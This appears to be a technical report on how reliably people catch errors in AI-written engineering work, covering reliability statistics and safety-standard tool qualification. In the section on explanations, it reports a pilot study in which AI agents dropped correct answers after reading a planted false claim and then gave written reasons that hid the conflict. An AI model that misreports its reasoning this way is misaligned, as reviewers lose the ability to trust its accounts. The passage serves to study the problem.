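Studies of technical reviewers are smaller and provide less information about catch rates. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026), 32 software practitioners reviewed four short Python files while a device tracked their eyes. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some parts as AI-generated and varied which parts.

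The practitioners spent up to 60% longer looking at complex code when it had the label, but they didn't read it more closely, judging by how far their eyes jumped between points. Twenty of the 32 said they used the same criteria for labelled and unlabelled code, and 14 used the prompt in the label to help understand or check the code.

The files contained planted faults, but Khojah and colleagues didn't score how many the practitioners found. They cite earlier research in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs, so a label might help. They also cite a study in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a machine had written the change. That could be a mistake if the same machine also wrote the tests, since Hamdi and colleagues found code and tests that shared an error in their finite element study.

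Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026) measured defect detection in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* by asking 34 computer engineering students to inspect the written requirements for two simple video games, one with ChatGPT's help and one without. Each document had about 40 requirements, and about half of them contained a warning sign of a defect, such as a vague word or a number that contradicted another requirement.

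The students were less accurate at finding these problems when they used ChatGPT, and they saved no significant time. They generally did better in the second session, but those who had used ChatGPT in the first improved less. The models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, are now old, and a current model might find more of the problems itself. The effect on learning is still a concern, because a firm that has its junior engineers review AI output from the start may end up with weaker reviewers.

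Neither experiment measured what share of errors experienced engineers catch when they review a model's calculations or hazard studies, though that figure would be much more useful. Until someone measures it, a firm has little basis for assuming that its reviewers catch 90% of errors, or even half.

### Experts doing their own work

Automation bias may be weaker when people review work that they understand and care about. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. Most of the nine used paid online workers or gave experts tasks unlike their usual work. The three that had experts do realistic tasks found much weaker bias. The four studies that found no bias also had experts do realistic tasks.

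*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports similarly encouraging results from a randomised trial. In 477 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings (9.1%), pathologists corrected a diagnosis they had got wrong without AI. They changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 32 readings (0.6%), and only 12 of those met the paper's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

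This result is good for the patients, but it doesn't show how often the pathologists caught the AI's errors. The 12 cases are a share of all the readings, most of which probably came with correct AI answers. The number could be low because the pathologists resisted bad advice or because they received very little of it. Distinguishing the two would require dividing by the number of wrong answers seen, as Dratsch and colleagues did.

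Dratsch's radiologists were also experts on a familiar task, and many still followed wrong suggestions, so expertise alone doesn't prevent this. One difference may be that no patient's care depended on their ratings. An engineer who must sign a real design has more reason to be careful, but also has deadlines that volunteers in an experiment don't.

### Rare errors and long documents

People tend to check a tool less carefully when it is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues quote a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate tools than with tools whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who finds a mistake in every tenth calculation has good reason to keep looking, but after 300 correct calculations the same reviewer may start to skim or explain away an odd figure.

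Better models therefore reduce accepted errors by less than they reduce total errors. Suppose a model gets 10% of calculations wrong and a reviewer catches 80% of those errors, so 20 in every 1,000 calculations get through. A new model gets only 2% wrong, but the reviewer relaxes and catches 40%, so 12 get through. The new model makes one-fifth as many errors, but the number that get through falls by only 40%.

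Experiments may underestimate this effect because researchers usually include many errors to collect enough data. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), half of the mammograms showed cancer, far more than in ordinary screening. A reviewer's catch rate in a test with many errors may not hold during months of routine work.

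Long documents make the problem worse because models can write faster than people can check. A reviewer with two hours for a 200-row hazard study would have 36 seconds per row and no time to look for missing rows.

Some evidence suggests that people rely more on AI when rushed. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts relied more on AI recommendations under time pressure, while professional experience appeared to reduce their reliance. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites earlier research in which people were especially likely to skip independent checks when they had a lot to think about.

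In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, the workers spent an average of 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the rest. Practice probably explains some of the speedup. Time alone was almost unrelated to accuracy, but after the researchers adjusted for other differences between workers, the slower ones caught more errors and also raised more false alarms.

### The Deloitte report and AI-written safety documents

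Deloitte Australia's 2025 report for the Australian government cited nonexistent references, which shows how a review can miss errors that are easy to check. Anyone could have found them by looking up each reference. But someone who reads only to see whether the argument makes sense has no reason to do that, and an invented reference can look just like a real one. Reviewers could miss an invented clause number or material property in an engineering report for the same reason. It would help to assign one person to trace every reference to its source and another to judge the argument.

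Sometimes nobody reviews the document. In September 2026, TRADESAFE, a company that sells workplace safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in manufacturing, construction, warehousing, logistics and the skilled trades. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 399 of them knew how their employers produced safety documents, and 51% of those 399 said their employers used AI to help write them. Only 49% of respondents said that someone independently reviewed the AI's output before use.

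The answers depended heavily on the respondent's job.

| Respondents | Share reporting independent review |
|---|---|
| Company leaders | 74% |
| Supervisors and managers | 52% |
| Frontline workers | 36% |
| Safety professionals | 23% |

Safety professionals would often do such a review themselves, so their answer is probably more informative than the leaders'. EHS Today's *Is AI Causing Safety Errors?* (2026) describes the remaining 77% as not reporting a review. This group may include people who didn't know whether a review had happened, so the figure doesn't prove that 77% of documents went unchecked.

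Thirty-six percent of workers said they had seen an AI-generated safety document with a fault such as an outdated requirement or a missing step. One in five reported an adverse outcome linked to such a fault. The most common outcome was a near miss (11%), but 3% reported a serious injury. Only 18% said their employer had a formal policy on who was accountable for errors in AI-assisted safety documents.

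These figures are concerning, but they are a poor basis for estimating risk. Workers may have misjudged whether AI wrote a document or whether a fault in it caused an injury, and several may have described the same event. TRADESAFE also has a commercial interest in workplace safety. Tilo gives no comparable figures for documents written by people, which also have outdated and missing steps.

### Siddique's model of how to combine analyst and AI

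Siddique argues that an AI-written hazard study can narrow what an engineer thinks about, so the way people and AI work together matters as much as the quality of the AI. To show this, Siddique compares four arrangements, assuming that one analyst working alone finds 85% of real hazards (*h*) and the language model finds 65% (*m*).

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes a draft and one analyst reviews it | *m* + (1 − *m*)*sh* | 68% |
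| Analysts and the model work separately, then combine their lists | 1 − *cb* − (1 − *c*)(1 − *h*)^*k*(1 − *m*) | 88% |
| The analyst finds the hazards and the model does the paperwork | *h*(1 − *pd*) | 84% |
| The analyst works first and the model suggests additions | *h* + (1 − *h*)*a*(1 − *r*)*m* | 90% |

When the model writes first, *s* is the share of the analyst's usual ability that remains for finding hazards missing from the draft. Siddique calculates it by multiplying four factors:

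- 0.8, because the draft narrows the range of hazards that the analyst considers
- 0.3, because the analyst spends 70% of the effort checking what is in the draft
- 0.7, because the analyst drops some hazards that the model didn't list
- 0.6, because managers allow less time once a draft exists

The product is about 0.10, so the analyst finds 0.10 × 85%, or about 8.6%, of the hazards that the model missed. Together, the model and the analyst find 65% + 35% × 8.6% = 68% of the hazards.

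For separate work, Siddique sets the number of analysts (*k*) at three, the strength of the link between the participants' blind spots (*c*) at 0.3, and the probability of a shared blind spot (*b*) at 0.4. For paperwork, the probability that the model's work affects the analysis itself (*p*) is 3%, and the share of hazards this would affect (*d*) is half. When the analyst works first, the analyst accepts 70% of the model's suggestions (*a*), and the model loses 30% of its ability (*r*) because the analyst's list steers it.

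The 68% figure depends mostly on the assumption about effort, which alone lowers the result from 89% to 72%. Under this assumption, an analyst who spends 30% as much effort searching finds 30% as many hazards, but analysts usually find more in the first hour of a search than in the fourth. Siddique calls the values illustrative and says they don't come from measurements of safety engineers.

For a draft to be worthwhile, reviewing it should at least match the lone analyst's 85%. By the same formula, this requires the reviewer to find at least 57% of the hazards that the model missed. Researchers could measure that share directly by giving engineers incomplete drafts and counting the missing hazards they add.

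A better model would also help. Siddique states that once the model finds 74% of hazards, an analyst reviewing its draft does as well as one working alone, but the correct threshold from the paper's own formula and values is about 84%.

The 88% for separate work comes from three analysts and a language model, so comparing it with one analyst's 85% is unfair. With one analyst, the formula gives 84.3%. With three analysts and no model, it gives 87.8%, so the model contributes almost nothing to the 88%.

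The 84.3% figure also shows a problem with the formula. Combining an analyst's list with the model's can only add hazards, so the combined list can't contain a smaller share of them than the analyst's own 85%. If the analyst's omissions and the model's were unrelated, the combined list would contain about 95% of the hazards. With overlapping omissions, the true figure should be between 85% and 95%.

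The highest figure, 90%, is for a single analyst who works before the AI does. The formula for this arrangement only adds to the 85% of hazards the analyst finds alone, so it can never give a lower figure. Siddique writes that time pressure applies here too, but the formula leaves it out. If analysts expecting AI help rushed their first analysis and found 15% fewer hazards, the result would be about 81%, which is worse than having no AI.

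Siddique's numbers therefore don't establish which arrangement is best. The underlying concern is still reasonable, because people follow wrong suggestions, and checking a draft can take time that a reviewer might have spent looking for what the draft left out.

### Remedies for weak review

Some experimental evidence supports having reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's. Liu and Gao cite research in which asking people to decide first reduced their reliance on wrong advice. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that people use AI more appropriately and make more accurate decisions when they first form a hypothesis, then use AI to test it.

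Whether reviewers work through a problem before or after seeing the model's draft may matter less for some tasks. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and others in which AI advice improved clinicians' diagnoses whether it came as a first or a second opinion. Working first also loses much of the time that a draft would save. A team could work first only on the parts where an error would do the most harm, for example by listing the ways a reactor could explode before opening the model's table.

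Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between reviewers can overstate quality when they have all seen the same AI suggestions. Two engineers who read the same AI draft may both accept an incorrect pressure value and overlook a hazard the draft omits. A second reviewer should therefore start from the drawings, without seeing the draft or the first reviewer's comments. Comparing the two reviewers' separate hazard lists also makes it possible to estimate how many hazards both missed.

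Planting known errors can reveal weak review, though it doesn't prevent it. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test of AI review in which researchers planted 65 defects in scientific code and also made 69 harmless changes. Automatic checks and an AI reviewer together stopped 64 of the defects.

The chosen reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol, caught 46 of the 47 defects that reached it but also rejected 40 of the 69 harmless changes. Other models raised fewer false alarms but missed more defects. The test needed harmless changes as well as planted defects because otherwise a reviewer that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

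A firm could test its engineers in the same way. If it plants 20 errors in a hazard study, some of them by deleting rows, and the reviewer finds 14, the estimated catch rate is 70%. The 95% interval runs from about 48% to 85%, so the firm would need to combine results from several reviews. Planted errors also make mistakes less rare, which may keep reviewers alert. They have to resemble the model's real mistakes, or the result will be misleading, and someone must keep a list of them and correct every one before anyone uses the study.

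Showing sources, a popular remedy, can make people too trusting. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, their rate of adopting correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but their rate of resisting wrong advice fell from 92% to 35%.

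The citations may not have caused all of that change. The physicians themselves judged whether a source supported an answer, and someone who already believes an answer may see more support for it. Still, a citation isn't enough to protect people from a wrong answer.

Explanations have similar limits. *AI Consilium* cites an experiment by Jabbour and others in which biased AI advice lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. An explanation can also hide where an answer came from. In a small pilot by Roy and colleagues, AI agents answered questions about medical images and then received a false statement attributed to a radiologist. Claude Opus 5 abandoned its correct answer in 10 of 13 cases. Agents that changed their answers usually cited the image in their written reasons and almost never mentioned the conflict.

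Intermediate results are more useful when a reviewer can check them quickly. Liu and Gao cite research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the AI's answer was easier than solving the problem alone. For the misread cantilever, a paragraph explaining why a 3.2 mm deflection is reasonable would probably make the error harder to spot. Listing the width as 50 mm and the depth as 100 mm next to the relevant part of the drawing would let a reviewer find the error in seconds.

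The evidence for limiting each reviewer's workload is indirect. Time pressure and mental load increase reliance on AI, but none of these experiments tested a daily limit on pages or rows. A firm could find a suitable limit by planting errors in batches of different sizes and seeing where the catch rate begins to fall. If reviewers find most of the planted errors in 40 rows but a much smaller share in 200, the firm should divide the work among more people or have the model produce less.

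## How much error remains after several checks, and how much testing would prove it

Firms often run an automated check on a language model's work before a person reviews it. The risk then depends on how many errors get past both, which can be more than one would expect from the two catch rates.

### Errors that survive the first check

Let *e* be the share of results that are wrong at the start, and let *c*₁ and *c*₂ be the shares of errors that the first and second checks catch. If someone corrects every error that a check finds, the residual error rate is

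*e* × (1 − *c*₁) × (1 − *c*₂)

with another factor for each further check. Suppose a model produces 1,000 analyses and 100 are wrong. A numerical check that catches 90% of the errors leaves 10, and a reviewer who catches 60% of those leaves 4, or 0.4% of the analyses.

In this formula, *c*₂ is the reviewer's catch rate for errors that have already passed the numerical check. A firm is more likely to know the reviewer's catch rate for all errors, which can be very different. Suppose 80 of the 100 errors are obvious and 20 are subtle.

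| Kind of error | Number | Caught by the numerical check | Caught by the reviewer, if given all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 80 | 80 | 56 |
| Subtle | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 60 |

The reviewer catches 60% of all errors but only 20% of the subtle ones. The ten errors that pass the numerical check are all subtle, so the reviewer finds two and eight remain, twice as many as before. The misread cantilever, which passed the checks on units, forces and mesh, is one such error.

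Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe a similar effect in separately written programs. An input that makes one program fail is probably a hard one, so it is more likely to make the next one fail too, even if the two teams never spoke. Language models also tend to share errors, so replacing the reviewer with a second model wouldn't remove the problem.

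A firm that knows only the overall catch rates of 90% and 60% can't work out how many errors remain after both checks. The reviewer might catch all of the ten errors that the first check missed, or none of them.

### False alarms

After the numerical check, the reviewer has 910 analyses to read, of which 900 are correct. If the reviewer wrongly queries 5% of the correct ones, 45 queries will be false alarms. Catching 60% of the 10 incorrect analyses would add six queries, for a total of 51, while catching 20% would add two, for a total of 47. If each false alarm takes half an hour to resolve, the reviewer spends about 22 hours on them.

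Improving the numerical check makes this ratio worse, because fewer real errors reach the reviewer while the number of false alarms hardly changes. A reviewer whose queries almost never uncover a real error may stop raising them. HSE, the UK's workplace safety regulator, similarly advises against sounding control-room alarms for anything that doesn't deserve the operator's attention.

HSE also gives a rough limit on how reliable a person can be assumed to be. In a well-designed system, safety assessors typically assume that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a failure rate of one in a hundred may be achievable. These figures are for someone responding to an alarm. A reviewer looking for an error in a document has no alarm, so a firm would need good evidence before assuming that the reviewer catches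 more than 90% of errors.

### Estimating the errors nobody found

Planting known errors, or seeding, can also show roughly how many real errors a reviewer missed. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20 planted errors and seven real ones, there were probably about ten real errors (7 / 0.7), so about three remain. With so few planted errors, the number remaining could be anywhere from one to eight.

Planting errors before the first check is better than planting them between checks, because the firm can then measure the combined miss rate without assuming anything about how the checks overlap. If a firm plants 200 errors in a model's analyses and 16 get past both the numerical check and the reviewer, the combined miss rate is 8%, with a 95% interval of about 5–13%. But if the planted errors are all obvious, the firm could measure a 70% catch rate for a reviewer who finds only 20% of subtle errors.

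Two reviewers who work separately can estimate how many errors remain without planting any, just as two hazard-study teams can. If one finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, with 6 in common, the second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's errors, which suggests 20 in total. Together they found 16 different errors, which would leave about 4 unfound. The estimated total is the product of the two counts divided by the number in common. Ecologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking and releasing the animals from one catch and counting the marked ones in a second.

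With counts this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. If the reviewers had found 8 errors in common, the estimate would be 15 in total with one unseen, and if they had found 4 in common, it would be 30 with 12 unseen.

Shared blind spots make the estimate too optimistic. Suppose the document contains ten more errors that neither reviewer could have found, perhaps because both use the same outdated design guide. Their lists would not change, so the estimate would still be 4 unseen errors when there were really 14. Very easy errors also lower the estimate, because both reviewers find them and the overlap grows. The estimate can be too high if one reviewer concentrates on loads and the other on materials, since they will find few errors in common however thorough they are. The estimate is best treated as a minimum when the two reviewers have similar training and the same instructions.

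### What a clean test shows

A firm can also test its whole process, including the checks, on cases with known answers. If the true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*) when *p* is small. That chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. If all *n* trials succeed, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/*n*.

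By this rule, 300 trials without a failure show a failure rate below 1%, and showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm would then need about 47,000 trials in total to show the lower rate.

A process must have a true error rate well below the target to have a good chance of passing the test. Showing that the residual error rate is below 0.4% takes 750 trials without an error, but a process with a true rate of exactly 0.4% would achieve that only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, a process would need a true rate of about 0.014%.

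### Failure per demand and per hour

IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, uses four safety integrity levels (SILs). Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives the range of failure rates for each level. The table adds the number of clean trials needed, under the 3/*n* rule, to show the least strict rate in each range.

| Level | Failures per demand | Clean demands | Failures per hour | Clean hours |
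|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ to 10⁻² | 30 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ | 300,000 (34 years) |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² to 10⁻³ | 300 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 million (340 years) |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ | 3,000 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁸ | 30 million (3,400 years) |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵ | 30,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 300 million (34,000 years) |

Failure per demand suits a system that acts only occasionally, such as an emergency shutdown. Failure per hour suits one that acts more often or continuously, such as a controller that keeps a reactor's temperature steady. HSE puts the dividing line at one demand a year. At that rate the two measures are equivalent, so a shutdown system that fails once in 10,000 demands fails about once in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ times per hour.

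In civil aviation, the usual target is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per flight hour. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that this gives about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They don't consider the target unreasonable, since an aircraft has many critical systems, but they note that it excluded software faults. The US aviation regulator's current guidance, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), bases the acceptable probability of a failure on its severity and averages that probability over flight hours. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by the 3/*n* rule would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years.

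These targets apply to equipment that performs a safety function, not to engineering analyses, but they are still a useful comparison. To reduce the residual error rate from 0.4% to 1 in 10,000, the upper limit for SIL 4, a third check would have to catch 97.5% of the errors that passed the first two.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli, two NASA engineers, argued in 1993 that testing could never establish the reliability required of flight software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. On average, it would run for 1.1 million years before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

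The first of two possible shortcuts they consider is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Removing the first six bugs from one experimental program cut its failure rate per input from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

The other shortcut is N-version programming, with a majority vote among three versions of a program. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail in the same hour about three times in 100 million hours. But if shared failures occurred once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would most likely reveal none, and the system would fail over 300 times as often as engineers had calculated. The same reasoning applies to a model's errors and the checks on them.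 Engineers would have to measure the rate of shared failure directly, which takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate of the whole system.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different method. They show that, for someone with no earlier knowledge of a system, the probability that it will run another *t* hours without failure after *t*₀ hours without failure is *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). After 1,000 hours without failure, there is a 50% chance of another 1,000 but only a 0.1% chance of another million.

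A good record with similar products gives only limited assurance about a new one. If a development method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance of success next time is (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 92%. This estimate assumes that the new project resembles the earlier ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a good measure of how similar two software projects are.

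Neither paper shows that every useful failure rate is impossible to demonstrate. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take 1.3 years instead of 1.1 million, though they considered such systems rare in flight control. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini reject the fixed limits of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand that others had attributed to them. They write that the limit depends on the system and the evidence, and that faster computers have made much longer tests possible. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014), Ashmore argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

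Language models used for calculations are closer to the exception than to flight control. An office that needs 20 stress calculations a day could run 30,000 test calculations through the model within a few days. The difficulty is marking the answers. At ten minutes each, an expert would need 5,000 hours. A validated solver could mark the answers overnight, but no such program exists for a hazard study.

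### Starting with some knowledge of the system

Bayesian methods let an assessor use what is known before testing begins. The assessor starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and updates it as results come in. A strong prior can greatly reduce the testing required, but the assessor has to justify it.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate how the choice of prior changes the number of demands a system must face before an assessor can be 99% sure that it will handle the next 46 correctly. One assessor treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. A more cautious assessor specifies only how likely the rate is to fall in each of three ranges, then assumes the worst distribution consistent with those probabilities.

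| Failures during the test | Demands needed, equal probabilities | Demands needed, cautious assessor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 |

Being cautious requires ten times as much testing when nothing fails. With some choices of ranges, no amount of success after a single failure would be enough. The calculation counts a failure even after someone has fixed its cause, because the fix may not have worked.

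Some assessors start from the probability that a program has no faults at all. Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, express the probability of failure as the chance that the program is faulty multiplied by the chance that a faulty one would fail. If an assessor is 99% sure that a program is fault-free, and a faulty one would fail once in 100 demands, the probability of failure is 1 in 10,000 per demand. This approach could work for a small program that checks stress limits, particularly one with a formal proof, but it can't work for the language model, which is already known to make mistakes.

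### Reliability statistics for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to language models. It defines reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure, given the share of the work that each kind of task makes up (the operational profile). Suppose 90% of an office's tasks are calculations that fail 1% of the time, and 10% are hazard entries that fail 20% of the time. The average failure rate is 2.9%, and the chance of completing 50 tasks without a failure is only about 23%. A benchmark that tested only one kind of task would give a very different estimate.

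Their method also uses results on one kind of task to improve the estimate for related kinds, such as programming in another language. It starts from a set of priors instead of a single prior, so it gives a range of reliability estimates. Its main limitation is that every task must start in a new session with no memory of the last. The researchers say that agents and long conversations, where one step depends on another, need a fundamentally different model. This limitation excludes much of the work in which an agent writes, runs and corrects simulation code.

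*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) takes a simpler approach and treats each response as a separate trial. In a calibration test, a small Google model answered each safety-related prompt 100 times at each temperature. It failed about 5.5% of the time at temperature 0 and 7.6% at temperature 1. Most of the failures, such as answering a request the model should have refused, matter little in engineering, so the method is more relevant here than the rates. Broadwater argues that benchmarks with three or fewer samples per prompt can hide such failures. Even 100 samples are few, since by the 3/*n* rule a prompt with 100 acceptable responses could still fail up to 3% of the time.

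In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), Broadwater acknowledges that responses may not be independent, in which case the uncertainty would be larger than the formulas indicate.

### When clean trials prove less than they seem to

The 3/*n* rule applies only to work similar to the test cases. If unusual calculations make up 2% of an office's work and the model gets 40% of them wrong, its overall failure rate is at least 0.8%, or 80 times the 0.01% bound from 30,000 error-free routine trials. Drawing the test cases at random from the office's past work would reduce this problem, though past work won't include new kinds of structures.

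Repeated trials on the same problem also provide less evidence than trials on different problems. If a firm reaches 30,000 trials by running 6,000 problems five times each, and the runs are as closely correlated as those Zhou and colleagues measured on programming problems, the design effect is about 4. The 30,000 trials are then equivalent to about 7,500 independent ones, and the bound rises from 0.01% to about 0.04%.

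If test results might be correlated, a long run of successes can eventually reduce confidence in a system. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, consider an assessor who has this doubt and begins 75% sure that a system fails no more than once in 100,000 demands. At first, each success makes the assessor more confident that the system meets SIL 4. After enough successes without a failure, confidence starts to fall, because it becomes more plausible that the tests are too easy or that the program marking them is missing failures. In some cases, a few failures would leave the assessor more confident than none. A firm whose language model scores perfectly on thousands of tasks therefore has good reason to plant some wrong answers and see whether the marking catches them.

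Imperfect marking weakens the bound even when the trials are independent. If the marker detects only a share *d* of the failures, the bound becomes 3/(*nd*). With 30,000 clean trials, a marker that catches 90% of failures gives a bound of 0.011%, and one that catches 20% gives 0.05%. If the marker uses the same wrong formula as the model, it will never detect that error, however many trials are run.

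A model can also change before the testing ends. A firm that collected its 30,000 trials from real work, at 100 a day, would need 300 working days, and the provider might update the model several times in that period. Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no limit to how much harm a bad software fix can do to reliability, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long run without failures. A model update can change far more than a bug fix does. Trials on the old version are still some evidence about the new one, but the 3/*n* rule applies only to trials of the version in use, so the firm would have to start again or keep using the version it tested.

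## What current standards and regulators require

Engineers have long relied on software that can produce errors, such as compilers, which turn source code into instructions a chip can run. Safety standards therefore already set conditions for relying on a tool. Those conditions also apply to language models, but engineers wrote them for very different software. Most rules specific to AI are still drafts.

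### Check the output or qualify the tool

A firm that uses a software tool in safety-critical work usually needs little evidence about the tool itself if it checks the tool's output as thoroughly as it would check a person's work. To skip some of that checking, the firm usually has to qualify the tool first, which means producing evidence that the tool does its job correctly. The amount of evidence depends on how much harm an undetected error could do.

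The main software standard in aviation is DO-178C, and a companion document, DO-330, covers tool qualification. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*, a briefing from a company that sells testing tools, quotes DO-178C on the purpose of qualification, which is broadly to ensure that a tool provides at least as much confidence as the work it replaces. Rapita Systems, another vendor, tells customers that even a commercial testing tool needs qualification if nobody plans to review its output.

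### A model that writes braking code for a car

ISO 26262 is the functional safety standard for road vehicles, and its Part 8 covers software tools. If a language model writes the code that controls a car's brakes, engineers would classify the model in four steps:

1. Rate the hazard. The standard has four levels, from A to D, based on how badly people could be hurt, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could regain control. Sudden loss of braking would normally be level D, the strictest.
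2. Decide whether an error by the tool could put a fault in the car or hide one. Here it could, because the model's code runs in the brakes.
3. Judge how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or detect such an error.
4. Combine the second and third answers into a tool confidence level (TCL).

| Confidence that the process would catch the model's errors | Level | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
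| High | TCL 1 | No qualification needed |
| Medium | TCL 2 | The firm must qualify the model |
| Low | TCL 3 | The firm must qualify the model, generally by stronger methods |

For level D hazards, the standard most strongly recommends testing the tool against its requirements and developing it under a safety standard. It gives less weight to a good record in earlier projects. No general-purpose language model is known to have been developed under such a standard, so a carmaker would in practice aim for TCL 1.

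The result then depends on the third step, which is a judgement rather than a measurement. A carmaker might claim high confidence because an engineer reads every function and the code passes its tests. That claim is reasonable if other people wrote the tests from the braking requirements. It is much weaker if the same model wrote the code and the tests, because both can contain the same mistake, as Hamdi and colleagues found in finite element code. ISO 26262 doesn't require the carmaker to measure what share of planted errors its reviewers catch.

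### The same code in an aircraft or a crane

Under DO-178C, engineers first assign the software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor. A fifth level, E, is for software that can't affect safety. Engineers then consider how the tool is used. *AMC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA, matches that use to one of five tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

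| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes software that flies on the aircraft | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks software, and its results justify skipping other work too | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Checks software, and replaces only that check | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

If the aircraft's braking software is level A and nobody fully verifies the code the model writes, the model would need tool qualification level 1 (TQL-1). Rapita Systems notes that the testing required for the strictest tool levels approaches that for level A software.

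A model that only reviews the code would need TQL-4 or TQL-5, because a reviewer can miss an error but can't introduce one. This less strict requirement makes less sense when another language model wrote the code, since the two models may make the same mistakes.

IEC 61508, the standard for industrial systems, has a simpler scheme in Part 3. Class T1 tools, such as text editors with no code-generating features, can't affect the running program. T2 tools, such as test programs, can miss a fault but can't create one. T3 tools, such as compilers, produce something that contributes directly or indirectly to the running program. A language model that writes the braking code for a factory crane is a T3 tool. It is arguably still T3 if an engineer retypes its suggestion, since the suggestion contributes indirectly.

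For a T3 tool, the firm needs a document that defines the tool's behaviour, an assessment of how it might fail, and evidence that it behaves as documented. Without that evidence, the firm has to control the faults the tool could introduce, which for a language model again means checking the code thoroughly.

None of the three standards forbids using a language model to write braking code. A firm can do so today if it checks the code as rigorously as the standard requires for code written by a person. But it can't count on saving much of the checking time, which is often a large part of the cost.

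### Why a language model is hard to qualify

Qualification evidence applies to one version of a tool. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a program that uses formal methods to look for faults in code, lists what DO-330 requires: a document stating what the tool should do and what it doesn't cover, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting and resolving anomalies, and control over which version developers use. Each release that changes the program's capabilities may need to be qualified again, which is already hard for developers of a conventional research tool. *Foundation Models for Software Engineering of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) points out that requalification is slow and expensive, while new language models come out often.

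A firm can keep using the same version of an open model by saving a copy, but it depends on the provider to keep a hosted model's version fixed. EASA's guidance also calls for an impact analysis when a tool's operating environment changes, and a hosted model's environment could include server software the customer never sees.

Repeatability is a separate problem. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) explains that DO-178C assumes the same input always gives the same output, so that engineers can trace each requirement to the code that meets it and test the result. It quotes an earlier aviation study of neural networks, which found that the link between requirements and implementation in machine learning is "statistical rather than deterministic".

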